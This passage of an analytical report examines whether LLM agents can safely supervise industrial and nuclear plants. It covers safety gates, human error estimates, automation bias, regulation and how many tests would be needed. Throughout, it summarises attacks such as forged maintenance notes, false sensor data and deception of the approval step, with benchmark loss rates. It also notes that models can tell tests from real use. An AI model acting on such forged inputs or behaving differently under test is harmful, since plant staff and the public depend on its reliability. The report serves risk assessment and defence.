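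Delay is a smaller problem. *SiLR*'s check took at most 30 milliseconds and Rafy's usually took less than one millisecond, while a language model takes seconds to answer. A detailed reactor simulation would take longer than these checks. Somebody also has to handle each rejection, usually a human operator in Rafy's and Xia's designs.

### What remains for the protection system

A gate doesn't replace the protection system, which responds to the state of the plant rather than to a proposed order. Automatic safety injection, for example, works even if the agent ordered nothing or the gate's simulation predicted no problem. The protection system therefore covers two of the gate's main gaps, failures to act and errors in the simulation, under the conditions that the protection system's designers anticipated.

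The gate can stop orders that the protection system would detect late or not at all, such as the one that uncovers the tank's heater. It can also prevent unnecessary shutdowns by blocking an order before the plant reaches a trip limit.

This arrangement works only if the protection system is separate from the agent and the gate, so that neither can delay or cancel a trip. The protection system also needs its own sensors. Otherwise, an attacker who can falsify one set of readings could defeat the agent, the gate and the trip together.

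The gate is probably least reliable after a trip, while the reactor still needs cooling. Its simulation then has to represent a damaged plant with some equipment out of service, and its usual fallback of leaving the plant as it is may be the most dangerous choice.

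## Would human operators resist better, and can a human approver catch the error?

When a gate blocks an order, a person usually has to decide what happens next, and many plant owners would want a person to approve an agent's orders anyway. How much human review helps depends on how easily people are deceived. Lee and colleagues tested no human crew in their simulated control room, so their study has no human rate to compare with its loss rates of 23.7% and 37.5% under fresh attacks.

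### How engineers estimate human error

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant estimate how often its operators will make mistakes, a practice called human reliability analysis. One method, SPAR-H, comes from Idaho National Laboratory. Boring and Blackman, who work there, report that industry and regulators use it widely. The analyst starts with a base probability of error and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and the quality of procedures.

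The reference page *SPAR-H* gives two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that the action value reflects simple slips in tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, even just deciding to act. Most tasks include both, so the analyst adds the two probabilities.

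Suppose a crew has ten minutes to recognize a leak and start a pump. Starting the pump takes two minutes, including a small margin, which leaves eight for the diagnosis. If the crew needs all eight, the time is "barely adequate", and SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis value by 10. Unexpected alarms and a threat to the plant count as high stress, which doubles both values:

diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

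action: 0.001 × 1 × 2 = 0.002

The crew would fail about one time in five, compared with one in 90 under ordinary conditions. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same cause twice, so if the crew is stressed only because time is short, the analyst should apply just one of the two factors. With the time factor alone, the crew would fail about one time in ten.

SPAR-H counts perceived time pressure as stress and rates the time actually available as a separate factor. If an attacker invented a deadline, an analyst following this rule would multiply the ordinary error rate by two for high stress or by five for extreme stress. Even the fivefold increase may be too low, because a crew that believes the deadline may skip the same checks as a crew that is really short of time. None of SPAR-H's eight factors represents an attacker who chooses the situation. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA,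 separates failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. It could help an analyst describe which kind of failure a forged message caused, but the analyst would still need measurements of how often such messages work.

### How often people fall for a false message

The closest human equivalent of a false authority attack is a hospital experiment. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger who claimed to be a doctor telephone 22 nurses and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug. (The pills were harmless.) Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, but 21 of the nurses set out to give the dose, and an observer had to stop them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it.

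Phishing success rates also vary greatly. Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of the UC San Diego Health hospital system over eight months. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update a password, but about 31% clicked on one about the holiday policy. Security training made little difference to how often employees clicked.

Industrial staff fall for phishing emails too. The attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 first got into the grid companies' networks this way. But such incidents show only that a message worked, not how many others failed, and hospital staff may be more or less suspicious than staff at a power company.

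None of these figures can be compared directly with the results for the LLM crews, because they count different things.

| Figure | What counts as a failure | What the person or crew faced |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H base value, 1% | A failed diagnosis | One task, with no attacker |
| Phishing, 2% and 31% | Clicking on a link | One email |
| Telephone order, 95% and 11% | Being ready to give the overdose | One call |
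| NRT-Bench, 23.7% and 37.5% | The simulated plant loses a critical safety function | Up to ten messages from an attacker who adapts |

Getting someone to click is much easier than causing the loss of a safety function, which may require several people to make mistakes. The NRT-Bench attacker also had unusually good feedback, and the simulation leaves out advantages a human crew would have, such as recognizing a voice or calling the maintenance department on a number they already knew. A fair comparison would require licensed operators to face the same messages in the same simulated plant.

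### Two crews that went wrong without an attacker

At Three Mile Island, the crew misread several signs, including the misleading lamp. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the coolant's pressure, rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps. A thermometer in the pipe behind the stuck valve read high, but they attributed the reading to a smaller leak they already knew about. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crew kept to its wrong diagnosis for nearly 138 minutes. The leak stopped after a supervisor arrived for the next shift and had a backup valve closed.

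Nobody had forged anything, but the crew treated each new reading as consistent with what they already believed. An attacker who supplied a plausible explanation for an alarm would exploit the same habit.

Chernobyl is the usual example of deference to authority. In April 1986, the crew was preparing a turbine test when the reactor's power fell far below the planned level. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, went ahead with the test. According to Xiao and colleagues, his authority weighed on the shift foreman, Aleksandr Akimov, and through him on the reactor operator, Leonid Toptunov, so neither pressed his concerns.

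Deference was only part of the cause of the accident. In 1992, an international group of nuclear safety experts revised its earlier report and put more weight on the reactor's design. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods at first increased the power in part of the core, a flaw that nobody had properly explained to the operators. A bolder crew might have refused the test, but it would not have known that the shutdown button was dangerous.

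### Can language models stand in for human crews?

Xiao and colleagues tried to reproduce both crews with LLM agents, hoping to estimate how human teams fail. For each accident, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 play a senior, a middle-ranking and a junior crew member. At the start of each round, the agents read a scripted account of what the plant has done, then speak in order of rank. The Three Mile Island simulation has 15 rounds of about ten minutes each, and the Chernobyl simulation has 12 rounds of about two minutes each.

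A run passes if it matches several features of the historical record at once. For Three Mile Island, these include a delay of 100 to 170 minutes before anyone makes the correct diagnosis. Ten of 23 usable runs passed for Three Mile Island and ten of 19 for Chernobyl. All the failures came from one measure, the share of incorrect decisions about procedures. A language model scored this measure, and the scores ranged from 0 to 100%.

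The best match seems to be the delay at Three Mile Island, which averaged 134.8 minutes in the runs that passed. But whenever an agent reached the right diagnosis too early or acted more rationally than the real operators had, a hidden moderator, another LLM agent, privately told it to change its behaviour in the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents found the problem much sooner.

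These corrections came mainly in rounds 4 to 12, up to about minute 120. In all 23 usable runs, the agents then reached the diagnosis between minutes 130 and 140. The delay therefore probably reflects when the moderator stopped holding them back, rather than how long a human crew would take.

The result on deference has a similar problem. In all 42 usable runs, the scoring agent rated the crew as suppressing 100% of dissent. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the agents' interaction, since no agent had explicit orders to keep quiet. But the agents' instructions described how readily each character deferred to superiors, and the moderator also corrected juniors who challenged them.

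The cast for Three Mile Island is also inaccurate. It lists George Kunder as the junior operator, but he was a senior technical manager who reached the control room after the accident had begun. It leaves out Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, the two operators who were at the controls.

The simulation shows that language models can play a deferential crew when their instructions and a moderator push them towards it, which is a useful warning for anyone who writes a chain of command into the instructions of an LLM crew. The simulation does not provide an error rate for people. The early diagnoses in the pilot runs also do not show that the model would have done better than the real crew, because it had almost certainly read about the accident in training.

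### Why a human approver may miss the error

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. An automated message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

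Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then compared students who monitored a set of gauges with and without an automated aid. The aid was usually right but failed to report some events. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those events, and students with it noticed 59%, although both groups had the same gauges.

Approving an agent's requests encourages the same behaviour, because nearly all of them will be sound. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the approver will see a harmful one about every 250 days, after approving thousands of sound ones.

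The approver's own skills may also decline. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported that airline pilots used to automation could still fly by hand fairly well, but often struggled to track the aircraft's position or recognize failed instruments without it. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that doctors can lose skill too. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28% of the time before their clinics introduced an AI aid and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Judging whether a reactor is behaving normally is closer to these monitoring and recognition tasks than to steering by hand, and an approver who rarely runs the plant would get little practice at it.

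Even an alert and skilled approver can miss an error if the agent is their only source of information. Suppose the agent on the heated tank acts on a forged maintenance note and writes, "The gauge reads half a metre low. Request approval to lower the target by half a metre." The request follows from the stated reason. It doesn't mention the note, so the claim about the gauge looks like the agent's own finding, and nothing on the approver's screen contradicts it.

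SPAR-H has a correction for situations like this, where one error makes the next more likely. Suppose an independent approver would make a mistake with probability P = 0.01. If the approver's decision depends heavily on the first person's, the formula is

(1 + P) / 2 = 0.505,

so the approver would miss about half of the errors instead of one in a hundred. With low dependence, the formula is (1 + 19P) / 20, or about 6%. Analysts use these formulas for successive human errors, and nobody has calibrated them for a person checking a language model. They still illustrate how much an approval can lose in value when both decisions rest on the same account.

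### Adjusting the system to the operator

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group that simulated the two accidents, proposes a system that takes the operator's condition into account as it guides them through procedures on the screens of a digital control room. One part simulates the operator's thinking to estimate workload and the time each task needs. Another uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. A gate combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. If the operator seems overloaded or likely to make a mistake, it may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and must wait for approval.

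The researchers tried this on a reactor simulator with graduate students, who each carried out shutdown procedures for 20 to 40 minutes. The paper first gives the number of students as three and later as six, but six fits better with the roughly three hours of data. The system estimated that one of three operator roles had far more work than the others and identified a task that required 11 consecutive steps on the screen. Its time estimates reportedly matched the students' recorded actions closely.

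These results concern workload and timing. Xiao and colleagues do not report whether students made fewer mistakes with the system than without it, and their study included no attacker. The design could also make things worse, because it requires more approvals from operators who are already overloaded. An attacker might overload them by flooding the control room with messages. An estimate of how tired or busy the operator is also doesn't show whether the agent's suggestion rests on a forged note.

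### What happened when attackers targeted the approval step

In one group of NRT-Bench attacks, the attacker tried to get a dangerous action past the console that stands in for a human supervisor. In the replay, each model faced 14 such sessions. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost a critical safety function in three of them (21%), Gemma in two (14%) and Qwen in one (7%). With so few sessions, even the difference between three losses and one could easily be due to chance.

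Fresh attacks of this kind succeeded in 37.5% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 49.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, well above each model's average. Attackers also tried to have the safety advisor overruled, which requires the plant's highest class of authority. GPT-5.4-mini crews lost a function in 29.7% of those sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 crews in 31.2%.

These figures don't show how often a human approver would be deceived. Unlike a person, the rule-based console could not feel pressure from a superior, or become suspicious and call the maintenance department. Lee and colleagues also do not report how many of the losses followed an approval, and in some sessions the crew may have damaged the plant through actions that did not require approval.

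### An approver with separate evidence

Supporters of human approval can reply that much of this evidence concerns people with poor information or little freedom to disagree. A person who reads the plant's instruments directly, sees the original message and its sender, and can refuse without penalty is a different safeguard from one who approves an action based on an agent's summary. The two hospital experiments fit this argument, although they differed in several ways. Nurses who knew the drug and could talk to colleagues mostly refused the order. At Three Mile Island, someone who had not spent two hours defending the wrong diagnosis got the leak stopped.

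But separate instruments help only if people use them. The pilots and students in the automation experiments had other readings in front of them, and so did the crew at Three Mile Island. An owner could ask the approver to record the relevant reading before seeing the agent's recommendation, or mix in harmless test requests that the approver should refuse, so that refusing stays a normal part of the job. Both measures take time, which an approver has when someone wants to lower the level of a tank but may not have during an emergency.

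Like a gate, an approver can't correct an order that the agents never propose. If an attacker has persuaded the agents that a leak is a false alarm, the approver has to notice the leak on their own instruments and be able to start safety injection without the agents.

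## What would have to be shown before such a system was deployed?

No government appears to have written rules specifically for language models that supervise plants. An owner would have to find evidence that meets both recent guidance on AI and much older rules on safety equipment.

### What the security agencies advise

Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (OT) in December 2025. They warn that AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for ...".

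They are less strict about other decisions. Owners should limit "active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", and any process that uses AI should have "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. Owners should also decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant goes back to running without it.

This wording is open to dispute because it calls for a limit rather than a ban, and because the agencies use "safety" only for the physical safety of people and property. In the heated tank, production and safety decisions are hard to separate, since a low enough level target uncovers the heater. The owner could still argue that the target is a production decision and that only the trip is a safety function. The agencies also describe language models as typically running on business networks, perhaps with data exported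 from the plant. An agent that sends commands to the controllers would be a very different arrangement.

The guidance is voluntary, so an owner who ignored it would break no law.

### What nuclear regulators have said

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without people. The regulators stress that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. In the hardest cases, a failure could significantly affect safety and nobody has time to check the output before it takes effect, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must make up for its failures.

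The regulators write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance. Safety may therefore have to come from the equipment around the AI. The regulators also think AI-specific nuclear standards are unlikely to be available soon, and one regulator's approval would not bind the others.

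The NRC has separately reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that they are generally sufficient for AI but need clarification in some areas. That position was still on its website in November 2026. (The site now calls AI "super intelligence", a term the agency adopted after a presidential order of 29 September, according to NRC's *Super Intelligence*.) Nuclear Engineering International lists safety-related software, training and human factors among the gaps. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the agency was considering more specific requirements.

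Only licensed operators may use the controls that directly change a reactor's power, and only people can hold the licence. "Generally sufficient" therefore does not mean that the NRC would allow a language model to use those controls. An agent that did so would probably need a new rule or an exemption.

Regulators are also working through hypothetical cases with plant operators and developers in RegLab, a project of the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). The first case was an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants concluded that even an AI system that can explain its output needs several independent layers of protection where the safety implications are high. They also called for standards for verifying AI.

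The second case was closer to an LLM agent. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting hosted by KAERI in May 2026, where about 40 people from eight countries discussed AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. The meeting's report is forthcoming, and the next case will be remote operation.

### European law and the technical standards

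The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. A safety component can be any part whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover an agent that changes setpoints at a power station. However, the Act's preamble describes these components as ones that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, so a supplier might argue that a supervisor is ordinary control equipment and falls outside the definition. Chemical works are not on the list, although the Act could still cover an agent there as part of a regulated product.

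The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs and make it resistant to attack, including inputs designed to make the model fail. People must be able to oversee, override and stop the system. The Act originally required this from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

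It is unclear what would count as oversight. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies how people and technology work together in nuclear control rooms. An approver who sees only the agent's summary might satisfy the wording of the law and still miss a forged maintenance note.

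Technical standards are no further along. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers AI in functional safety more broadly but contains no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that can only influence one indirectly. An LLM supervisor would normally belong to the second group, because it can push the plant towards a trip by setting bad targets. A specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in 2025.

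### Putting a number on safety

IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, such as the trip on the tank, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function won't work when needed. A SIL 2 trip fails less than once in 100 demands, and a SIL 3 trip less than once in 1,000. For functions that act more often or all the time, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

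An engineer works out the level from the risk the owner can accept. Suppose the tank would overheat once in ten years without a trip, and the owner accepts one fire in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail with a probability of at most

(1/5,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.002,

which is SIL 2.

Now suppose that a language model takes over the supervision, and attackers persuade it to uncover the heater once a year. With the same trip, the owner should expect

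1 × 0.002 = 0.002 fires a year,

or one in 500 years. To get back to one in 5,000, the trip would need a failure probability of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. So the agent affects the risk even though nobody relies on it for protection.

A safety integrity level (SIL) also sets rules for how engineers specify, write and review software. Nobody writes out a language model's behaviour line by line, so most of these rules can't be applied to it. The required failure rate is also a problem. Bye notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Being correct 94% of the time means failing 6% of the time, which is about 60,000 times too often.

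### How many clean tests would be enough?

Suppose the agent fails a test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that p is small. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

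The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 60 failed attacks on *SiLR*'s grid agent therefore show, at most, that the agent's failure rate is below about 5%. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

The table applies this to the four levels.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
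|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

Running this many trials is feasible in a simulator. If each trial takes an hour, 3,000 trials take 125 days on one simulator, or about a day on 125 copies running in parallel.

Making the trials independent is harder. In Xia's experiment, for example, three Claude models caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests with false solar data and no persuasive message. If those trials were independent, the failure rate would be below about 1.7%. But they consisted of 29 situations, each given to three models with two kinds of false data. If a model that handles a situation safely once nearly always does so again, the experiment contains little more than 29 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. An owner who runs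 the same hundred scenarios thirty times has the same problem.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) set out a more basic limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose nobody knows anything about a program's failure rate beforehand, and it then runs for a time t₀ without failing. On a standard set of assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

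t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has worked for a year has about an even chance of working for another year. Airliner software is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. To have even odds of running that long without failing, it would first have to run for more than 100,000 years without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered mathematical proofs, good development practices, the record of similar programs and other evidence. They concluded that these help, but not nearly enough to establish such a rate before the program goes into service. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about testing.

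A plant supervisor may not need to be that reliable, but the same formula applies. An agent that makes 40 decisions a day takes 75 days to make 3,000. If it made no mistakes in that time and the owner had no other evidence, the owner could expect an even chance of a mistake in the next 75 days.

### Why clean tests don't cover attackers

The calculations so far assume that the tests resemble what the agent will meet at the plant. The failure rate they estimate is

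p = Σ D(x) f(x),

where x is a possible input, D(x) is how often that input occurs, and f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it. An attacker replaces D with a different distribution, one concentrated on the inputs where f is highest. A tiny p is compatible with an input on which the agent fails every time.

For example, suppose one in a million ordinary messages always makes the agent uncover the heater. A test with 3,000 random messages would miss it 99.7% of the time. More tests would eventually find it, but an attacker can write a message that never occurs in ordinary traffic. D(x) is zero for such a message, so no number of random tests will find it.

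An owner could hire attackers and count how often they succeed, but the result would depend on who the attackers are. Xia notes that the results for adapted attacks on the grid gate hold only for the attacks the program searched. The success rate that Kurakin and colleagues measured against Gemini 4 Argon also depended on the attacking model and the number of attempts, so it makes little sense to call it the model's failure rate.

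Results can shift even when no attacker adapts. Xia tuned several gates to reject 10% of safe requests, but they rejected 15 to 18% on new cases from the same simulator.

### How long a test result stays valid

A test result applies only to the exact system tested. For an LLM agent, that system consists of the model version, its standing instructions, the tools it can call, the documents it can search and the software that connects them. Changing any of these produces a different system, and there is no reliable way to calculate how different it is.

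Small changes to a prompt can have opposite effects on different models. Xia gave the three Claude models 23 unsafe requests where the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase. When the prompt also explained how to check the voltage, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a reader of the new instructions would have expected all three models to improve.

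Engineers disagree about how much testing to repeat after an update. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, suggest that a well-established model may need only a limited set of tests after a minor version update, to confirm that it hasn't got worse. Limited retesting is normal practice with ordinary software, where an engineer can see which parts changed. It also keeps the cost down, which matters if owners would otherwise never install a security fix.

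However, a limited retest is hard to justify for resistance to attack. Retraining changes the numbers inside a model in ways nobody can inspect, and the newer of two Anthropic models resisted some attacks better and others worse. The three nuclear regulators similarly write that when a system keeps learning in service, earlier confirmation of its performance "can quickly become obsolete".

An owner who rents a model over the internet may not control when it is updated. The supplier can retire the tested version, so the contract would have to guarantee a fixed version for long enough to test its successor. Running a downloadable model on the plant's own computers avoids this problem, but such models have so far been much easier to attack.

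### A safety case that claims nothing for the model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. If nobody can show how often the model fails, the owner can try to show that its failures would not make the plant unsafe. Bye suggests that where an AI system works alongside conventional ones, the safety claim may rest on the conventional systems alone. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe a similar approach, in which conventional equipment limits what the AI can receive and send.

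For the heated tank, the argument might go as follows:

1. The agent can send only two commands, a level target and a temperature target. A separate controller, which the agent can't change, accepts levels from 1.6 to 2.4 metres and temperatures from 60 to 75 °C.
2. Assume that an attacker controls the agent completely and sends the worst permitted combination at the worst time, as often as possible.
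3. Show by calculation and physical tests that the heater stays covered and the liquid stays below 95 °C.
4. Assume that the level controller fails as well. Show that a low-level trip and a high-temperature trip, with their own sensors and wiring, still cut off the heater.
5. Show that the agent has no connection to either trip, and that the tank is also safe if the agent sends nothing.

No part of this argument depends on the model, so it still holds after an update, a changed prompt or a successful attack. An engineer can check each step with established methods. This is probably the only kind of safety case for an LLM supervisor that a strict regulator could accept today.

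It has several weaknesses, though. The first is that the trips may have to act more often, as in the calculation with one fire in 500 years. CNSC, ONR and NRC give an example of this with AI that doesn't control anything. It analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to work more often than its designers intended. An owner would therefore have to limit and monitor the rate of trips, so the argument would again depend on how the model behaves.

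The approach also suits some plants better than others. A tank is safe once the heater is off, but a reactor needs hours or days of correct decisions after a shutdown, and its safety case relies on operators to make many of them. If a language model replaces those operators, the safety case has to include a claim about the model's reliability. An owner who makes no such claim can use the model to run the plant more efficiently, but not to justify a smaller crew.

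Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the missile-program experiment, has also criticized safety cases in general, arguing that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The equivalent mistake for the tank would be to forget that the agent can also open a drain valve. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for hazards missing from the argument.

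### Attacking the exact system

Even with such a safety case, the owner needs to know how the agent behaves under attack, if only to estimate how often the trips will have to act. The test should use the exact model, instructions, tools and defences that the plant will use. The attackers should be able to adapt and know at least as much as a well-informed outsider. The test should also include runs with routine messages and with genuine warnings, which NRT-Bench's published results lack.

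The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds that could help. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes one of them, Mjölnir, where utilities and suppliers can upload an AI model for energy operations and run attacks on it. The results are meant to show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak data, and to allow direct comparisons between models.

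Stormbreaker, released in July 2026, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), the usual tests give different models the same fixed tasks. They vary only the model, which is one of many things that affect an agent's behaviour, so they can fail to predict how the agent will perform in use. Stormbreaker offers two other methods.

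In the first, configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more parts of the system, such as the instructions, the tools or the plant, and measures the effect. An owner could use this to check whether last year's results still hold after an update. In the second, limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario gradually harder until the model fails. On the tank, a tester might start with one forged maintenance note, add a false gauge reading, and then send both while a pump is failing. The owner learns more from the point at which the agent fails than from a pass rate on easy scenarios.

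The department's announcement contains no test results. It suggests using Stormbreaker to find out how well AI supports defensive tasks and how attackers could use AI, which is not quite the same as testing an agent that supervises a plant. No testbed can remove the limit that Xia describes. Test results are useful mainly when an attack succeeds, because that proves the system has a vulnerability.

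### From the simulator to the plant

CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple tests on separate equipment, then running more realistic tests with real hardware, and only then testing in the live plant. Nuclear plants already have full-scope simulators, which copy the whole control room and calculate the plant's response in detail. Bye wants designers to decide early which tasks go to people and which to the AI, and to test the two working together in simulated conditions before installation.

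The sequence for an LLM supervisor might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent can do | What the owner needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Run a simulated plant, with and without attackers | How often it makes dangerous decisions or fails to act |
| Shadow mode | Read live plant data, while its proposals go only to a log | How often its proposals would have been wrong |
| Advice | Show its proposals to the operators | Whether the operators still notice errors and can manage without it |
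| Limited control | Change a few targets within fixed limits | How often it triggers a gate or a trip, and whether the fallback works |

Boring and colleagues provide a checklist for choosing tests in four phases, from preparing the data to monitoring the system in use. In each phase, the owner asks whether the model is built correctly, whether it works as intended, and how it compares with other versions. Each question has an automated test and a human review, which makes 24 categories. The checklist helps an owner notice that a kind of test is missing, but it does not set pass marks, and none of the categories is specifically about attackers.

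Each stage can also miss problems. A simulator may get the physics of a damaged plant wrong, and it contains only the faults and messages that someone thought to include. The model may also behave differently in a test than in operation. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often tell test conversations from real ones.

In shadow mode, the data are real, but the agent's decisions never reach the plant. If it proposes lowering the tank to 1.2 metres and the operator keeps it at two, the next reading is two metres, and nobody sees how the agent would have responded to an uncovered heater. Serious faults are also so rare that a year of shadow mode may not include one.

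Most companies now stop at the advice stage. Bye gives the example of a language model that sorts alarms during a disturbance while the operators continue their own analysis. If the model is wrong, they still have the original alarms. This is a sensible, low-risk way to learn about a model, provided the operators do continue their own analysis. People tend to check less when an aid is mostly reliable, so the safeguard can weaken as the model improves.

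A good record as an adviser is also weak evidence that the agent is ready for control. The plant's record shows how the agent and the operators did together, so it can look good even if the agent made bad suggestions that operators ignored. To judge the agent alone, the owner would have to log every suggestion and have someone assess it afterwards. Attackers also have less reason to target a system that can't move a valve, so years without a successful attack may only mean that nobody tried very hard. Their interest would probably grow once the owner connected the agent to the controls.

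An owner who plans to give the agent limited control should first repeat the attack tests and decide what would end the trial, such as a second unexplained trip in a month. Operators would also have to practise taking over, because manual fallback works only if the night shift can still run the plant by hand.
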